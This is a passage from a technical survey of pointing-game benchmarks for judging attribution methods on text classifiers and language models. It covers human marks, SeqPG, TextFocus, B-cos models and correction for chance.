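Automatic marks can also be wrong. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues (2023) had marked the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a later one. That benchmark scored methods by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the method ranks the subject first, ½ if second, and so on. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit averaged about 0.60 with the old marks and 0.81 on the new dataset, a difference as large as many of the gaps between methods.

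### Lists of words chosen by people

People can mark evidence for almost any task, including those for which neither grammar nor document labels help. For comparison with their automatic tests, Poerner and colleagues used a benchmark by Mohseni and Ragan (2018). It contains 188 newsgroup posts about medicine or electronics, each with a list of words that a person considered relevant to the topic. If gt(X) is the set of listed words in post X, the rule is

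hit(φ, X) = I[ rmax(X, φ) ∈ gt(X) ].

They excluded the posts that each network misclassified, 20 to 27% of the total, which left 137 to 150 posts per network. Such samples are small because human labour is expensive. With 150 posts and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably separate methods that perform similarly.

More seriously, a network may rely on words that no annotator would list, as the newsgroup classifier did with "Posting". Poerner and colleagues give another example, an electronics post by Joel Kolstad. The name "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network could easily learn it as a sign of that group. LRP marked the name as relevant, but the annotator did not. If "Kolstad" had been the top word, the method would have scored a miss even though it may well have identified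 a word the network used.

Human marks are still common targets. For the HateXplain benchmark, for instance, annotators highlighted the parts of a text that could justify their decisions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies comparison with these highlights as a test of plausibility, not faithfulness.

*ICE* (2026) gives some evidence that plausible explanations do not tend to be the faithful ones, which weakens the case for using human marks as a substitute. It measured how much the words an explanation selected overlapped with words that people had marked, and compared this overlap with a faithfulness score based on altering the input. On e-SNLI, a dataset in which people explain whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model tested. The researchers caution that this means no detectable relationship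 at their sample size, and results from a single dataset may not hold for other tasks.

Lists of words marked by people are suitable for testing whether readers will find an explanation sensible. Marks that do not depend on a reader's judgement, or planted words whose role is known in advance, are better for finding out what the network used.

### Real facts among borrowed ones

Question answering lets a tester mark evidence without judging individual words. In 2019, Sydorova and colleagues tested a system that fills in blanks, as in "Chicago is the third most populous city in ____". The system uses a database of facts and a collection of sentences, and the attribution methods score whole facts.

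The researchers made the "fake" facts that they mixed with a question's own by picking another question at random and replacing the people and places in its facts with those from the original question. For example, one original question was about Patrick Bateman, a Wall Street serial killer in a novel and film, and the question picked at random was about the division of Judea. The sentence "This year Herod divided Judea into four kingdoms" became "This year Herod divided Wall Street into four kingdoms". Without the replacement, the system would have ignored the borrowed facts, because it considers only facts that share a name with the question.

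A method gets a hit if its highest-scoring fact is one of the originals. The researchers compared LIME with input perturbation, which works like word removal but takes out one fact at a time. They also tested the system's attention weights, which give a separate set of scores for each of the three passes in which the system weighs the facts.

The researchers then checked the ranking with 25 people, mostly computer scientists and IT professionals, who completed 600 tasks. Each task showed a question, an answer that two systems agreed on, and the five facts that one attribution method ranked highest for each system. Participants judged which list explained the answer better. One system was much more accurate than the other, but participants did not know which. In the table, a human score of 1 means that everyone definitely preferred the more accurate system's list, 0 means that everyone definitely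 preferred the less accurate system's list, and 0.5 means no overall preference.

| Method | Pointing-game accuracy | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation | 97% | 0.524 |
| LIME | 85% | 0.476 |
| Attention, third pass | 80% | not tested |
| Attention, average of passes | 78% | 0.386 |
| Attention, first pass | 69% | not tested |
| Random fact | 55% | not tested |

Both evaluations rank the three methods in the same order, which Sydorova and colleagues take as support for the automatic test. This support is modest, because three methods can be ranked in only six ways and two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. The difference between LIME and input perturbation in the human study was also not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

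The human scores are hard to interpret. For input perturbation, 73% of the votes were "difficult to say", and in 120 of its 200 tasks the two systems had the same top five facts. Its score is close to 0.5 largely because people often had nothing to compare. With attention, people clearly preferred the list from the worse system. This counts against using attention to help people choose a system, but it does not show which facts either system used.

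The automatic test may also favour input perturbation. The filter described earlier keeps only questions whose answer would change if all the real facts were removed. Input perturbation measures the same kind of effect, one fact at a time. It scored 97%, but some of its lead over attention could come from this similarity.

### The sentence that contains the answer

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) derives its marks from an existing dataset, SQuAD 2.0, which pairs questions with paragraphs from Wikipedia. The dataset gives the exact location of each answer, but some questions have no answer in their paragraph. The researchers turned this into a task of classifying whether the paragraph contains the answer. When a model correctly predicts that it does, the marked evidence is the sentence that contains the answer. Paragraphs without an answer have no such sentence, so the test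 excludes them, along with all wrong predictions.

They marked the whole sentence because the answer alone would be too narrow. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the paragraph includes "The capital of France is Paris", a model that has not already learned the capital needs the words around "Paris" to determine that the question has an answer.

Attribution methods usually score words, so the researchers had to turn word scores into sentence scores. They tried two rules, scoring each sentence by the sum of its word scores or by its highest word score. Using the highest score is equivalent to the original pointing game, since the top sentence is then the one with the top word. For one of their two models on SQuAD 2.0, the choice of rule changed which method did better. The plain gradient found the marked sentence in 81% of cases by the highest score and 91% by the sum,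 while integrated gradients found it in 87% and 86%. A random sentence was right 25% of the time.

LIME's score depends partly on the computing budget. It scored 70% by the sum with 100 altered copies of each text, but only 38% with 10. The researchers estimated that the default of 5,000 copies would have taken close to 200 days on one graphics processor.

Rychener and colleagues checked their marks by removing text. For the model above, which extracts answers, removing the marked sentence lowered the average probability of "yes" by 0.70, while removing everything else lowered it by 0.04. For the other model, trained directly on the yes-or-no task, the drops were 0.62 and 0.03. They conclude that the marked sentence is necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

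The evidence for "sufficient" is strong, but the evidence for "necessary" is weaker than they suggest. They note that the second model's probability changes by either 0 or 1 when text is removed, so an average drop of 0.62 means the model still output "yes" in about 38% of cases after the answer was removed. Something else in the paragraph was enough in those cases, and a method that pointed to it would have scored a miss. The gradient's score by the sum was also lower on this model, at 75%, and less reliable marks could explain part of the gap.

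### Evidence for a generated answer

A chatbot that answers a question from a set of documents writes a text instead of choosing a class, so there is no class score to explain. The usual replacement is the log-probability of the answer. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns each a probability given everything before it. For a prompt X and an answer Y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

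log p(Y | X) = Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines attribution for this setting. The tester divides the prompt into sources, which can be tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and the method scores each source for its influence on the answer Y. A source has influence if removing it would make Y less probable.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep a token's position in the prompt instead of removing the token. They average the answer's probability over every token that could have stood there, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability with the real token to this average.

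The pointing game applies directly to sources. A method gets a hit when the source i with the highest score τᵢ is in G, the set of marked sources. Recent tests of generated answers use this rule under other names, such as "top-1 attribution accuracy".

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, ran such a test on three question-answering datasets. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time from the prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change at each token of the answer. It uses the whole distribution over possible next tokens, not just the probability of the token the model wrote. When a model answered "A mosquito has two wings", ARC-JSD ranked highest the sentence that describes mosquitoes as having "a pair of wings".

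The test used 440 questions from TyDi QA, 1,000 from HotpotQA and 1,000 from MuSiQue, whose prompts averaged 4.8, 51.1 and 93.6 sentences respectively. If one sentence is marked, a random choice is right about one time in five on TyDi QA and about one time in ninety on MuSiQue. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of about 10.7% over the other methods on MuSiQue, using four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The other methods included ContextCite, which resembles LIME but uses sentences in place of words.

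A rule that checks only the highest-scoring sentence is a poor fit for questions that require several steps. One MuSiQue question asks for the birth date of a person who was part of Ratata, a Swedish pop group. Answering it requires one sentence that names Mauro Scocco as the group's singer and another that gives his birth date. ARC-JSD gave the birth-date sentence a score of 18.64 and the sentence about the group 0.11. This counts as a clear hit, although half of the evidence scored close to zero. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) instead reports F1, which falls both when a method misses marked evidence and when it selects the wrong text. On HotpotQA, its method's average F1 for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.43 on five-step questions.

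The marks in these datasets also vary in precision. HotpotQA identifies the specific passages that support an answer. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that MuSiQue labels whole paragraphs, though typically only one or two sentences in each matter. If a tester marks every sentence in a supporting paragraph, a method can score a hit by pointing to a sentence that doesn't matter.

A language model may also answer without using the documents. It could have learned the capital of France in training and ignored a sentence that states it. The ranking of sentences is then meaningless, but the pointing game still counts the top one as a hit or a miss. Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no passage when every sentence has a very low score. A tester could also check for this before the game by removing the marked sentences and dropping any question whose answer stays just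 as probable.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) bases its marks on measured influence. It puts a piece of information that points to a particular answer into the prompt and asks the model whether it relied on that information. The model's statement is correct only if it matches the information's measured influence on the answer. Failing to mention an influential piece is an omission error, and citing a piece without influence is a false attribution. The test concerns the model's own statements, but the same marks could be used to test attribution scores.

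The table matches each type of task to a suitable target.

| Task | Marked evidence | What gets a score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic or sentiment classification | Fragments whose label matches the prediction | Words | Matching fragments contain many irrelevant words |
| Predicting a verb's number | The subject, or any noun with the predicted number | Words | Other clues, such as "few", count as misses |
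| Any task, if the question is whether explanations look sensible | Words that people listed | Words | Measures agreement with people |
| Answering from a set of facts | The question's own facts, mixed with borrowed ones | Facts | Covers only questions that pass the filter |
| Deciding whether a text answers a question | The sentence that contains the answer | Sentences | Other sentences may be enough for a "yes" |
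| Writing an answer from documents | Supporting sentences or paragraphs | Sentences | The model may answer from memory |

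## Scoring the top word or the share of attribution

A hit depends only on the position of the highest score. A method can give the right word the highest score by a narrow margin, scatter the rest of its attribution over irrelevant text, and still get full credit. The alternative, attribution share, is the positive attribution inside the marked evidence divided by all positive attribution in the input. The two rules can rank methods differently, and both are sensitive to how the tester prepares the scores.

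### The grid formula

The share rule also came from image recognition. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, arranged nine pictures from nine different classes in a 3×3 grid and had the attribution method explain each class in turn. This test is now known as the grid pointing game, or GridPG. If p(x) is the positive attribution for class c at location x, with negative values counted as zero, the score for that class is

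s(c) = Σ p(x) over the picture of class c / Σ p(x) over the whole grid.

A method scores 1 if it puts all its positive attribution in the right picture. If it spreads that attribution evenly over an n×n grid, it scores 1/n², because each picture covers 1/n² of the area. On a 3×3 grid, an even spread scores 1/9, or about 11%.

Böhle and colleagues used the pictures that the network classified most confidently, 500 from one collection and 250 from another. They reasoned that an attribution method can only be expected to highlight a picture if the network can classify that picture on its own. The formula also assumes that the network's evidence for a class comes only from the matching picture. Böhle and Schiele later helped develop a version that doesn't need this assumption, because each class score can depend on only one picture.

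### When the two rules disagree

Suppose a text has two segments, "The staff ignored us" from a negative review and "The dessert was superb" from a positive one. Two attribution methods explain the class "negative" with these made-up scores, listed in word order.

| Method | The staff ignored us | The dessert was superb | Top word | Attribution share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3, 1.6, 0.0 | 0.9, 1.2, 0.9, −1.0 | "ignored", a hit | 2.0 / 5.0 = 40% |
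| B | 0.5, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 | −0.2, 1.2, −0.3, −1.5 | "dessert", a miss | 3.6 / 4.8 = 75% |

Method A scores higher on hits but lower on share. It is more useful here for a developer who wants to know the single word that did most to produce the output, but it would mislead one who looks at the whole heat map, because most of its positive attribution is in the favourable sentence.

The share rule has its own weakness because faint scores add up. Suppose a method gives the decisive word 1.0 and every other word 0.02. Its top word is always right, but its attribution share falls from 75% with two segments of 25 words to 66% with two segments of 50 words and 54% with two segments of 256 words. All three heat maps would show one bright word on a pale background.

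The two rules also differ when part of a text goes against its label. If a favourable review includes a complaint, a faithful method should give the complaint some attribution for "negative". This lowers the score under the hit rule only if a word in the complaint has the highest attribution, but it always lowers the score under the share rule, so even a perfectly faithful method may score well below 100%.

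### Choices made before scoring

Some methods produce signed scores and others only magnitudes. Taking absolute values in the example above lowers A's share from 40% to 33% and B's from 75% to 53%, mainly because "superb" then counts as evidence for "negative". Absolute values are reasonable for finding every word that affected the output, but a poor fit for testing whether a method finds the evidence for one class.

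Gradient-based methods first give each word one number per embedding dimension, which the tester has to combine into a single score. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and gradient times input gives 0.8 and −0.7 for one word and 0.3 and 0.2 for another. The second word ranks higher if the tester sums the numbers (0.1 against 0.5), but the first ranks higher if the tester takes the vector's length, or norm (1.06 against 0.36). Wang and colleagues used the sum in SeqPG, their text version of the grid test, because it gave better faithfulness results than the norm.

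Current models also split less common words into pieces. If a model splits "unfriendly" into "un" and "friendly", a method might give the pieces scores of 1.4 and −0.6 as evidence for "negative". When the pieces are scored separately, "un" ranks above a word with 1.0 in the other segment, which counts as a hit. Adding the pieces' scores gives "unfriendly" 0.8, so the other word ranks first and the hit is lost. If these are the only scores in the text, adding the pieces' scores also lowers the share from 58% to 44%.

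Models such as BERT add a start token to each text and a separator token at the end of each segment, and these tokens can receive a lot of attribution. In one news example from Wang and colleagues, a Shapley method gave its highest score to the separator. A tester using the hit rule must decide whether to count that as a miss or use the highest-scoring real word instead. Under the share rule, if these tokens are included in the total, a method can lose points without giving any attribution to the wrong segment.

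In chat models, tokens outside the question can receive a large share of the attribution. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a set of questions, the tokens of the chat format received 36% of all absolute attribution, much of it on the start token. The question itself received 25%, and the text that the model had already written received another 29%. When the researchers held that text fixed, so that it could receive no attribution, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. Excluding tokens from the calculation can therefore change the order of the remaining words, while ignoring them after computing the scores does not.

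Ties are mainly a problem for the hit rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examined the rule in Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, which counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies inside the marked object. LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method, give every pixel in a patch of the image the same score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for first place. When the researchers picked one of the tied pixels at random instead, most of the two methods' advantage disappeared. In text, the Quantus rule would give the gradient a hit on every hybrid document for the capped toy classifier described earlier, even though every word ties at zero. The share rule is undefined in that case because the total is zero.

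### The sequence pointing game

Wang and colleagues describe SeqPG as a standardised version of the hybrid-document test. Each example consists of two segments with different labels. The segments come from AG News (news items on four topics), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) and HateXplain (toxic and non-toxic posts).

1. Choose texts longer than a fixed length and cut them to that length: 50 tokens for AG News, 256 for IMDB and 25 for HateXplain. These are roughly the median lengths, so the test leaves out about half of each collection.
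2. Keep a shortened text only if the ordinary model still classifies it correctly, with a confidence of at least 75%.
3. Join two texts from different classes in random order.
4. Have the attribution method explain both classes, one after the other.
5. For each class, calculate the attribution share of the matching segment, then average the two shares.

The researchers made 500 examples per model for AG News and IMDB. HateXplain had fewer suitable texts, so they made 269 examples for BERT, 310 for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 308 for RoBERTa (a retrained version).

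SeqPG explains both classes, not only the one the classifier predicts for the joined text, so the tester never has to discard an example because of that prediction. However, one of the two explanations usually concerns a class that the model didn't predict for that text.

### Why attention always scores 50

Explaining both classes fixes the result for attention weights in advance. Suppose the weights on the words of segment A make up a fraction α of the total, and those on segment B make up the rest, 1 − α. The weights are the same whichever class the tester asks about. The share for A's class is therefore α, the share for B's class is 1 − α, and the average is

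½ (α + 1 − α) = ½.

The score is 1/2 whether the attention within each segment is concentrated on the decisive word, falls entirely on one comma or is spread evenly over all words, as long as the total excludes the separators. If the total includes them and they hold a fraction σ of the attention, the score is (1 − σ)/2.

Wang and colleagues therefore list a score of 50 for attention on every model and dataset. They give the same score to a classifier that selects a set of words before it predicts a class, because its selection doesn't depend on the class either. The gradient norm of the class probability would also score 50 in a two-class task, since it produces the same map for both classes.

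So attention can score 50 on SeqPG even if it finds the right words. The same weights could do very well under the hit rule. If the model outputs "negative" because the negative evidence is stronger, and attention is highest on the strongest evidence, the top word will be in the right segment. SeqPG penalises attention for not separating the evidence for one class from the evidence for another, which is a real limitation but could be established without an experiment.

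### Results for B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues designed SeqPG to evaluate B-cos language models, which are ordinary models altered to make their calculations easier to trace. A standard network layer multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a constant, the bias. A B-cos layer has no bias. It scales the weights to length one, written ŵ, and computes

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

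The cosine measures how closely the input matches the pattern in the weights. With B = 1.5, a cosine of 0.81 leaves 90% of the usual output and a cosine of 0.25 leaves half, so training favours weights that closely match useful patterns. Because no layer adds a constant, the network is equivalent to a single set of weights for any one text. Each word's score is its embedding times its weights, and the scores add up exactly to the class score. The researchers convert a pretrained model and train it for the task at the same time. This lowered BERT's accuracy by about one percentage point on AG News and HateXplain and three on IMDB.

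The table gives SeqPG scores from the later, fuller version of the paper. The first five methods explain ordinary models, and the last column covers the converted models. SIG is a version of integrated gradients that changes one word at a time and leaves the others intact. DecompX tracks each token's contribution through the layers of the network.

| Model and dataset | Gradient times input | SIG | LIME | Shapley sampling | DecompX | B-cos |
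|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 45.41 | 64.77 | 80.28 | 82.87 | 84.48 | 87.92 |
| BERT, IMDB | 49.42 | 59.09 | 60.15 | 71.29 | 63.27 | 70.43 |
| BERT, HateXplain | 47.24 | 66.38 | 57.61 | 67.17 | 66.76 | 77.57 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 44.15 | 66.43 | 66.73 | 78.31 | 90.38 | 86.63 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 47.20 | 59.04 | 50.81 | 65.85 | 72.80 | 74.05 |
| RoBERTa, HateXplain | 50.59 | 66.73 | 58.59 | 67.15 | 70.16 | 74.01 |
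| DistilBERT, AG News | 53.71 | 67.87 | 77.64 | 82.64 | not tested | 86.78 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 49.23 | 60.66 | 61.11 | 70.27 | not tested | 72.68 |
| DistilBERT, HateXplain | 46.60 | 58.55 | 56.49 | 64.44 | not tested | 74.89 |

The SeqPG scores don't fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that B-cos explanations are "consistently" more faithful than the alternatives. On AG News, DecompX on an ordinary RoBERTa scores 90.38, against 86.63 for the B-cos version. On IMDB, Shapley sampling on an ordinary BERT scores 71.29, against 70.43 for B-cos. Also on IMDB, DecompX scores 74.41 on a RoBERTa trained with Saloss, a rival technique for making models easier to explain, against 74.05 for B-cos. DecompX, the strongest competitor on RoBERTa, is missing from all three DistilBERT comparisons.

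Two of these three losses are by less than a point and probably mean little. If scores for single examples have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 500 examples has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.8 points. On HateXplain, the B-cos explanations lead the best method on the ordinary model by about 10 points for BERT and DistilBERT and by 4 for RoBERTa. The claim of consistency is also better supported by the paper's two word-removal measures, where B-cos does better than every method on the ordinary models in all nine rows.

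Scores are lower on IMDB than on AG News in most columns. Faint attribution can add up to more over a long segment, and long film reviews are also more likely to mix praise and criticism. But HateXplain has the shortest segments and its scores are low too, so length can't be the whole explanation. News topics may be easier to tell apart by their vocabulary.

### The method or the model?

The last column of the table differs from the others in both the explanation and the model. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) warn in *Optimising for Interpretability* that, in their own grid results, the same kind of explanation may score higher on one network than on another just because the first network has learned more robust and class-specific representations.

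An experiment with BERT on HateXplain helps separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues applied the B-cos formula to an ordinary BERT, where it leaves out the biases and so no longer accounts for the whole class score. The formula scored 70.20 there, 3 points above the best other method on that model, and 77.57 on the converted model. So most of the 10-point lead came from changing the model. But the conversion alone isn't enough, since gradient times input scored only 53.57 on the converted model.

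An earlier version of the paper also compared methods on the same converted BERT, which is the fairest way to compare explanations. The B-cos explanation scored highest on all three datasets, with 87.92 on AG News against 79.30 for LIME, and leads of 10 and 13 points on the other two. The researchers did not test DecompX on this model.

Oddly, some other methods scored much lower on the converted model than on the ordinary BERT. On AG News, Shapley sampling fell from 82.87 to 52.71, and SIG fell from 64.77 to 19.64, so about four fifths of SIG's positive attribution was in the wrong segment. Replacing words with a mask token may affect the converted model in unusual ways, but LIME replaces words too and lost only a point. The conversion seems to make a model easier to explain with its own built-in method and harder to explain with some others.

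DecompX is the practical choice for someone with an ordinary RoBERTa that sorts news by topic. The B-cos column is relevant only to those willing to convert and retrain the model.

The share rule can also miss bad word rankings. On HateXplain, raising B from 1.5 to 2.5 concentrated the attribution on fewer words. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.6%, and a word-removal score, which measures how far the model's confidence drops when the top-ranked words are removed, fell from 59.6 to 27.1. SeqPG hardly changed, going from 77.8 to 77.3. A map with only a few non-zero scores can keep a high attribution share as long as those few are in the right segment, even if it ranks the remaining words badly. Wang and colleagues add that very sparse maps can make the ratio unstable. If nearly all the attribution for one class disappears, the ratio becomes one tiny number divided by another.

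### TextFocus

SeqPG ignores negative attribution, although a word that counts against a class is also information. TextFocus, by Mariotti and colleagues, scores both signs. In its test texts, which the researchers call mosaics, the method should give positive scores to the target-class half of the sentences and negative scores to the rest. The researchers borrow four terms from the evaluation of classifiers:

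- TP is the positive attribution in target-class sentences.
- TN is the size of the negative attribution in the other sentences.
- FP is the positive attribution in the other sentences.
- FN is the size of the negative attribution in target-class sentences.

TextFocus = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

In the published definitions, TN and FN are sums of negative numbers. The formula would subtract them from the positive terms, so it only makes sense with absolute values. Before summing, the researchers divide each sentence's attribution by its number of tokens so that long sentences don't dominate the score.

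For the two restaurant segments, method A scores (2.0 + 1.0) / 6.0 = 0.50 and method B scores (3.6 + 2.0) / 6.8 = 0.82. B's strong negative score for "superb" raises its result. If a method never produces negative scores, TN and FN are zero and TextFocus reduces to a length-adjusted attribution share.

TextFocus and SeqPG are closely related in two-class tasks. If a method's scores for "positive" are its scores for "negative" with the signs reversed, both tests use the same four totals. SeqPG averages TP / (TP + FP) and TN / (TN + FN), while TextFocus combines the totals in a single fraction. With more classes, the assumption about negative attribution is harder to defend, because a joyful sentence need not be evidence against surprise.

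The researchers tested six methods on versions of DistilBERT trained for three tasks. SST-2 contains short excerpts from film reviews, IMDB contains whole reviews, and Emotion contains tweets labelled with one of six emotions. Each mosaic had four sentences for SST-2 and Emotion. For IMDB, each had two reviews of under 256 tokens, because DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens.

| Method | SST-2 (1,746 mosaics) | IMDB (7,014 mosaics) | Emotion (1,202 mosaics) |
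|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Mariotti and colleagues consider integrated gradients the best method overall when computing time is taken into account, although LIME does better on IMDB. They also note that LIME can explain the same text differently from one run to the next.

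They checked the test itself in several ways. On SST-2, integrated gradients averaged 0.91 on the trained model but 0.51 on a model with random weights, so the high score depends on what the model has learned. They also built Emotion mosaics from sentences that the model had misclassified. The scores were lower and more variable than for correctly classified sentences, but still high, which suggests that the model detected some evidence for the right label even when it predicted another. In a third check, they repeated one sentence several times in the same mosaic. Integrated gradients ranked its words similarly in each position, with an average overlap of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

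Four methods may have scored at chance level partly because of how the researchers set them up. For the plain gradient, they averaged the values over the embedding dimensions to get a signed score. That average shows what would happen if every number in a word's embedding rose by the same amount. No real change of word does this, so the sign of the score may be close to arbitrary. Gradient SHAP's result is harder to explain. Like integrated gradients, it averages gradients between a baseline and the input, but it picks the points at random and adds noise. One would expect the two methods to score similarly, and a poor choice of noise level could be responsible for the difference.

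The choice of baseline is another such setting. An all-zero embedding doesn't represent an absent word in these models, so the researchers tried five special tokens instead. Integrated gradients did well with all five and best with the token for unknown words. No token was clearly better than the rest for Gradient SHAP or for DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the input with its activity on a baseline.

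On DistilBERT with IMDB reviews, gradient times input scores close to 50% in both SeqPG and TextFocus, but LIME scores 85% in TextFocus and 61% in SeqPG. TextFocus gives credit for negative attribution and uses complete reviews, while SeqPG truncates reviews at 256 tokens, and the two teams ran LIME with different settings. Because of these differences, only scores from the same test can be safely compared.

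## Comparing accuracies with chance: the 2018 results

On one of the networks that Poerner and colleagues trained, their attribution method LIMSSE scored a hit on 94% of the Yelp hybrids and 85% of the newsgroup hybrids. These accuracies are not comparable as they stand, because a random word scored a hit on 69% of the Yelp hybrids but only 20% of the newsgroup hybrids.

The study dates from the months before transformers became the standard in language processing, and its five networks have older designs. The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks with gates, which control how much of the memory to keep at each word. The CNN is the convolutional network with five-word windows. The QGRU and QLSTM are quasi-recurrent networks, which combine neighbouring words by convolution and then pass the results through a simpler gated memory. Few people would choose any of these for a new classifier,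 but the problem of interpreting the scores is the same for any model.

### Why random pointing scores so well

For a single hybrid, the chance level is the fraction of its words that carry the predicted label. In the soup-and-noodles hybrid it is 8 out of 16, or 50%. The chance level of the whole test is the average of this fraction over all hybrids.

That average is above 50%, even with two classes, because the prediction depends on the text. The model will usually predict "positive" for a hybrid with seven positive sentences and three negative ones, and then 70% of the sentences count as correct.

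In the simplest case, all ten sentences are equally long, each label is set by a fair coin flip, and the classifier always predicts the more common label. The possible splits are as follows.

| Split of the ten sentences | Probability | Chance of a random hit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 24.6% | 50% |
| 6 to 4 | 41.0% | 60% |
| 7 to 3 | 23.4% | 70% |
| 8 to 2 | 8.8% | 80% |
| 9 to 1 | 2.0% | 90% |
| 10 to 0 | 0.2% | 100% |

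Weighting each chance by its probability gives

chance = (1/10) × Σ [C(10, k) / 2¹⁰] × max(k, 10 − k) = 0.623,

where k is the number of positive sentences, C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose them, and the sum runs from 0 to 10.

The random baseline of Poerner and colleagues scored between 66 and 70% on Yelp, depending on the network. They do not discuss this level, so any explanation of the gap is conjecture. One likely reason is that positive sentences were more common. If 65% of the sentences came from positive reviews, the same calculation would give 67.5%. Sentence length probably matters too, since a longer sentence contains more evidence and takes up more of the text. If lengths had a standard deviation of 60% of the average and the classifier chose the label with more words, chance would be roughly 65% even with balanced classes. One strongly negative sentence can outweigh six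 mildly positive ones, however, which must sometimes lower the baseline.

On 20 Newsgroups, random pointing scored 19 to 22%. When ten sentences are drawn evenly from twenty groups, the most common label covers 2.2 of them on average, so chance would be about 22% for a classifier that always predicted that label. It would be about 13% for a classifier that picked at random among the labels present. The observed figures are near the top of this range, which suggests that the networks usually chose a group with more than one sentence in the hybrid.

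Poerner and colleagues estimated chance by drawing one random word per hybrid. Averaging the fraction of correct words across hybrids is better because it removes the random error from sampling and takes no extra work.

### Correcting for chance

A simple formula puts tests with different chance levels on a common scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

With this correction, random pointing scores 0 and a perfect method scores 1. Poerner and colleagues did not make the correction. The table shows their GRU results with it applied, using chance levels of 69% for Yelp and 20% for 20 Newsgroups. The gradient-based rows explain the class score, not the probability.

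| Method | Yelp accuracy | Yelp corrected | Newsgroups accuracy | Newsgroups corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 94% | 0.81 | 85% | 0.81 |
| LRP | 92% | 0.74 | 82% | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 88% | 0.61 | 79% | 0.74 |
| Removing one word | 79% | 0.32 | 78% | 0.73 |
| Gradient norm | 61% | −0.26 | 45% | 0.31 |

LIMSSE did equally well on both collections after correction for chance. Word removal had almost the same raw accuracy on both, but with the same correction it did far better on the newsgroups.

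If a method found real evidence in a fraction g of the texts and picked a random word in the rest, its accuracy would be g + (1 − g) × chance. Solving for g gives the formula for the corrected score. On this interpretation, LIMSSE found evidence in about four fifths of the hybrids. Real methods do not fail at random, so this is only a rough guide.

A negative score means that a method did worse than random pointing, as LIME did in 2024 when Schoenegger and colleagues tested it on detectors of machine-written text. Poerner and colleagues attribute the gradient norm's poor results to the fact that it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. That would explain the norm's near-chance scores on the other four Yelp networks, but not the 61% on the GRU. Perhaps the parts of the GRU that respond to positive words were already close to their limit in a mostly positive text,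 so the few negative words had larger gradients.

Correcting for chance also changes comparisons between current models. In the agreement test by Arras and colleagues, LRP had an accuracy of about 69% on both BERT base and Llama 3.2 1B. Random attributions did much better on Llama, so LRP's corrected scores are 0.66 on BERT and 0.59 on Llama.

When chance is high, the formula magnifies small differences in accuracy. One percentage point of accuracy changes the corrected score by 0.03 on the Yelp GRU but only about 0.01 on the newsgroup GRU. The formula magnifies errors by the same factor, including any error in the chance level. It also cannot correct for faulty marks.

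### Which methods did well

LIMSSE has the network score thousands of runs of one to six consecutive words from the text. It then fits a linear model to the results and, as in LIME, uses the coefficients as the word scores.

The next table gives the range of accuracies across networks, in per cent. The first three columns cover five networks, and the last three cover the four networks that Poerner and colleagues trained for the agreement test. That test has two rules for a hit, "Subject" and "Number", and the number rule has separate columns for right and wrong predictions.

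| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Human marks | Subject | Number, right | Number, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, class score | 91–94 | 83–89 | 76–85 | 62–67 | 74–82 | 52–55 |
| LIMSSE, predicted class only | 78–84 | 78–84 | 52–57 | 41–44 | 51–56 | 39–43 |
| LRP | 84–92 | 79–89 | 72–85 | 86–91 | 91–95 | 52–63 |
| DeepLIFT | 85–94 | 78–89 | 70–84 | 85–91 | 90–95 | 52–63 |
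| Cell decomposition (no CNN) | 79–92 | 75–80 | 36–72 | 84–90 | 90–96 | 52–63 |
| Integrated gradients | 84–90 | 60–89 | 21–82 | 78–90 | 83–94 | 46–54 |
| Gradient times input | 77–88 | 59–89 | 14–80 | 56–81 | 59–85 | 34–46 |
| Removing one word | 61–87 | 54–82 | 33–80 | 79–81 | 84–87 | 43–45 |
| Blanking one word | 61–84 | 60–82 | 10–77 | 85–91 | 88–94 | 44–50 |
| Gradient norm | 61–70 | 25–79 | 7–74 | 19–63 | 22–73 | 9–19 |
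| Random word | 66–70 | 19–22 | 6–9 | 27 | 33 | 12–13 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | – | 66–67 | 76–77 | 21–27 |

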